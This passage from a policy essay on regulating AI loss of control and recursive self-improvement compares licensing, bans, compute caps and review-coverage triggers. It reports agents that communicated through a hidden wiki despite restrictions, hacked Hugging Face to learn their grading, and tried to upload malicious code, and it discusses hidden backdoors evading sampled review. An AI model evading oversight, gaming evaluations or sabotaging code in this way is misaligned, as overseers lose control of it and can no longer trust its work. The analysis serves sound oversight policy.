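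The incidents partly support her argument. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate, despite restrictions meant to prevent it, and how agents attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. Engineers who know about the wiki can block it in minutes, but that doesn't block channels they haven't found. If messages stop appearing on the wiki, the team may wrongly conclude that the agents have stopped communicating.

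Kapoor and Narayanan also write that the agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. A stronger sandbox would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but they might still have looked for the grading rules. Containment limits where an agent can act, while control would also require that the agent work on the exercise as its developers intended, or that the developers notice in time when it doesn't.

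Containment has another gap, which matters more for RSI. When agents write training code in a closed environment, people then carry that code out. If it contains a hidden fault, whether by accident or design, staff install the fault in the next model themselves, even though the sandbox worked perfectly. Only a reviewer or an independent test could catch the fault, so companies that automate research need better detection even if no agent ever escapes.

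The term "loss of control" doesn't indicate which specialists a company needs. Kapoor and Narayanan say the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis, and they look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity. An alignment researcher would want to know why the agents pursued the grading rules, and a security engineer would want to know why the network's security didn't stop them, so a company that hires only one of them will probably fix only part of the problem.

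### Licences and bans

A licence requires a developer to satisfy the regulator before it starts, whereas regulation usually makes a developer answer for harm afterwards. ControlAI proposes a regulator that would license frontier developers before, during and after development. It would also prohibit certain capabilities, including unauthorised replication, breaking out of an environment, and autonomous self-improvement. The group has also campaigned against "unbounded" systems, whose abilities nobody can reliably predict or limit in advance. In the American version of the plan, industry fees could fund the regulator, as they partly fund the Food and Drug Administration.

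The plan would cover both an escaping agent and an AI system that improves itself. But it is qualified by the words "unauthorised" and "autonomous", and a company that approves every copy and signs off on every successor could argue that neither applies. For unbounded systems, a developer would have to show what its model *cannot* do, which is hard when models recognise that they are being tested.

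Licensing also has older critics. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), written after OpenAI's Sam Altman and others had called for a licensing agency, predicts that licensing would be impractical and anti-competitive. Start-ups may be unable to afford the compliance departments that large companies can. Brookings still recommends technical and behavioural standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them, so the dispute is mainly about whether companies should need permission in advance. The competition objection is weaker for RSI than for AI in general, since few companies have the computing power to pursue RSI.

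A ban has to define what it prohibits. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the words "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines them, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Instead, the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

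Reason magazine points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. On that description, the bill would outlaw models that people already use. The magazine is hostile to the bill, but its reading of the text is fair. The wording matters because the penalties are severe. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, lists up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and Reason adds that reckless violations would count as well as intentional ones. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but the same model may both plan training runs and summarise hospital records, and a ban on possessing it would stop both uses.

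Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against RSI alone, which he thinks might attract Republicans. That bill would still need to define RSI, and the definition would largely determine whom the ban covered. If RSI means that AI takes part in building AI, the ban would cover every leading developer. If it means that AI leads most of the research, the ban would not have covered Anthropic in August 2026, when the company estimated that Claude led 26%. If it means that AI designs a successor with no people involved, the ban would stop nobody today, and a company could comply by keeping one employee to approve the AI's work.

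A law could restrict the activity rather than the model, but inspectors would then have to recognise that activity inside a data centre. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues against building superintelligence, describes chips that could help. Each chip would have a known location, connect only to approved chips, and need new permission after running the amount of computation a regulator had licensed. If each permission lasted an hour, a model that escaped onto such chips would stop within the hour unless somebody renewed the permission. The same hardware could therefore serve both sets of safeguards. It would be better at measuring how much computing a company used than at identifying what the computing was for, so it is better suited to rules that limit the amount of computing.

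Proposals about RSI often include verification because rivals have a reason to cheat. Conitzer analyses the decision to start RSI as a game in which another party faces the same choice. In a simple version with invented numbers, two companies each get 3 points if both wait and 1 point if both start. If only one starts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Starting is worth one point more than waiting whatever the other company does, so both start and end up with 1 instead of 3. If a treaty fines anyone caught starting 2 points, starting becomes worse than waiting once the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. Off switches create less pressure to cheat, since a company benefits from having a working one even if its rival has none.

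### A company that outgrows its reviewers

Much depends on what triggers a rule. Suppose a company employs 20 people to review changes to the software that trains its models. Each can check 15 changes a day, or 300 in total. AI agents produce 200 changes a day at first, and their output doubles every three months. Their daily output after *t* months is 200 × 2^(*t*/3), which reaches the reviewers' limit of 300 after about 1.8 months.

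| Month | AI changes per day | Share that people can review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 1.8 | 300 | 100% |
| 3 | 400 | 75% |
| 6 | 800 | 38% |
| 9 | 1,600 | 19% |
| 12 | 3,200 | 9% |

No agent escapes during the year, nobody is hurt, and the off switch works every time the company tests it. Three rules would treat the company very differently:

- **A rule triggered by incidents** never acts, because there is no incident.
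- **A rule triggered by capability** acts when a model can finish half of a set of week-long research projects unaided. The models start at 10% and gain five points a month, so they reach 50% in month 8. The company tests every three months and finds out in month 9, when people can review only 19% of the changes.
- **A rule triggered by review coverage** acts after 1.8 months, as soon as people can no longer check everything.

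The capability rule can act sooner than the coverage rule. With a pass mark of 15% and monthly tests, it would have acted in month 1, before the reviewers fell behind. But whoever sets the mark has to guess how a test score relates to lost oversight, while the coverage rule measures one part of oversight directly.

Coverage is also easy to fake. To check every change at the old pace, the company would need 214 reviewers for its 3,200 changes a day, or it would have to hold output at 300. It could instead tell the same 20 people to check 160 changes each, cutting the time per change in an eight-hour day from 32 minutes to three. Reported coverage would stay at 100%, but the reviews would be worthless. An inspector could guard against this by planting known faults among the changes and counting how many the reviewers find.

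Reviewing a random sample of changes is a reasonable way to catch common faults caused by carelessness. If 32 of the 3,200 changes shared the same fault, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But it would include a single sabotaged change only 9% of the time, so sampling is a poor safeguard against an AI system that hides one backdoor. A coverage rule might therefore require full review only for the parts of the software where one bad change could do lasting damage.

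### What each set of rules misses

A limit on RSI would not stop an ordinary agent from escaping. Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the summer's tests, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor them adequately. Focal News reports that the company later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models got access to outside networks. A model can escape control or reach an outside network without building a successor. Even a complete halt to automated research would leave existing models running, with the access and permissions they already have.

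Limits on RSI may also address the less likely danger. Salib doubts that an AI would want to improve itself and concludes that regulators should put more effort into other risks. His argument doesn't cover research that companies order an AI to do, but it is a reason not to delay every safeguard until models cross a threshold they might reach late or never.

Rules about loss of control can miss cases where people authorise the handover. A board might vote to let an AI system set the research budget, choose the experiments and decide which model to train next. The system follows its instructions, hides nothing and would shut down if told to. After two years, nobody on the staff knows how to run the programme without it, so nobody tells it to shut down. The company has no incident to report, and it would pass every year under a rule that requires only a working off switch, although its directors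 could no longer use the switch without stopping the business.

Such rules can also fall behind fast research. If new internal models arrived every two months, each building the next, three generations could pass between the EU code's six-monthly updates. A significant change should prompt an earlier update, but the company would first have to notice it.

Neither set of safeguards deals with people who keep full control of AI systems and misuse them. A government could forbid recursive self-improvement, contain every agent and still use obedient AI systems to watch its citizens.

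### Rules that join the two

Some people inside AI companies now treat the two dangers as one. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". The quote doesn't specify which constraints would be enough, and the American proposals differ on this.

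To guard against loss of control, Newsom's recommendations would have independent experts test models at every stage of training, development and deployment, have companies report more incidents, and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also let the state cap the development and use of RSI, which Newsroom America explains as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If a law kept that wording, a company could avoid the cap by adding a small amount of human input, and the state would have to rely mainly on the testing rules.

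Khanna's plan goes further on both dangers. According to Stan, no model could improve itself recursively until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves. The ban would also cover models that, on their own, rewrite their main goals or alter the systems that confine them and switch them off. The ban on such changes is easier to enforce than the ban on self-improvement, because an auditor can check whether a model has altered its shutdown controls without deciding what counts as research. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties. The agency would also set standards for sandboxes and kill switches. These standards could have addressed the summer's weak test environments, which a ban on RSI alone would have left unchanged.

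The Becker-Bonta bill is the most specific about pace, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls its limits "speed limits". It would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which the sponsors have not named. Each would publish monthly reports on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a lab can devote to AI systems that build more capable successors. Labs would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter.

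The waiting period would matter more as research got faster. If successive generations of AI took twelve, six and three months to build, a three-month wait after each would stretch the intervals to fifteen, nine and six months. The intervals could never fall below three months, however capable the models became, and reviewers would have that time to study each model before it helped build the next.

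The cap is easier to outgrow. A lab with 100,000 chips and a 20% cap could use 20,000 for self-improvement, but it could use 40,000 if it doubled its stock of chips. Better algorithms would also let it do more research with the same chips. Officials could correct for both in the quarterly reviews if they lowered the cap quickly enough. They would also have to decide whether an agent that speeds up a company's data storage is working on a successor, which is Jackson's question about routine development.

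KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), a separate report on the same day's legislation, describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation in January. But the federal government is trying to override state AI laws, so any of these rules could end up in court.

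Combining rules adds triggers and so produces more false alarms, a drawback that supporters seldom mention. If an incident rule, a capability rule and a coverage rule each independently gave one false alarm every ten years, at least one would give a false alarm in about 27% of years. A law that answered every alarm with a shutdown would soon lose support. The law could instead fit the response to the trigger. For example, the company with 20 reviewers would have to hire more people or hold back changes in month 2, bring in outside testers in month 9, and stop its agents at once if one of them escaped.
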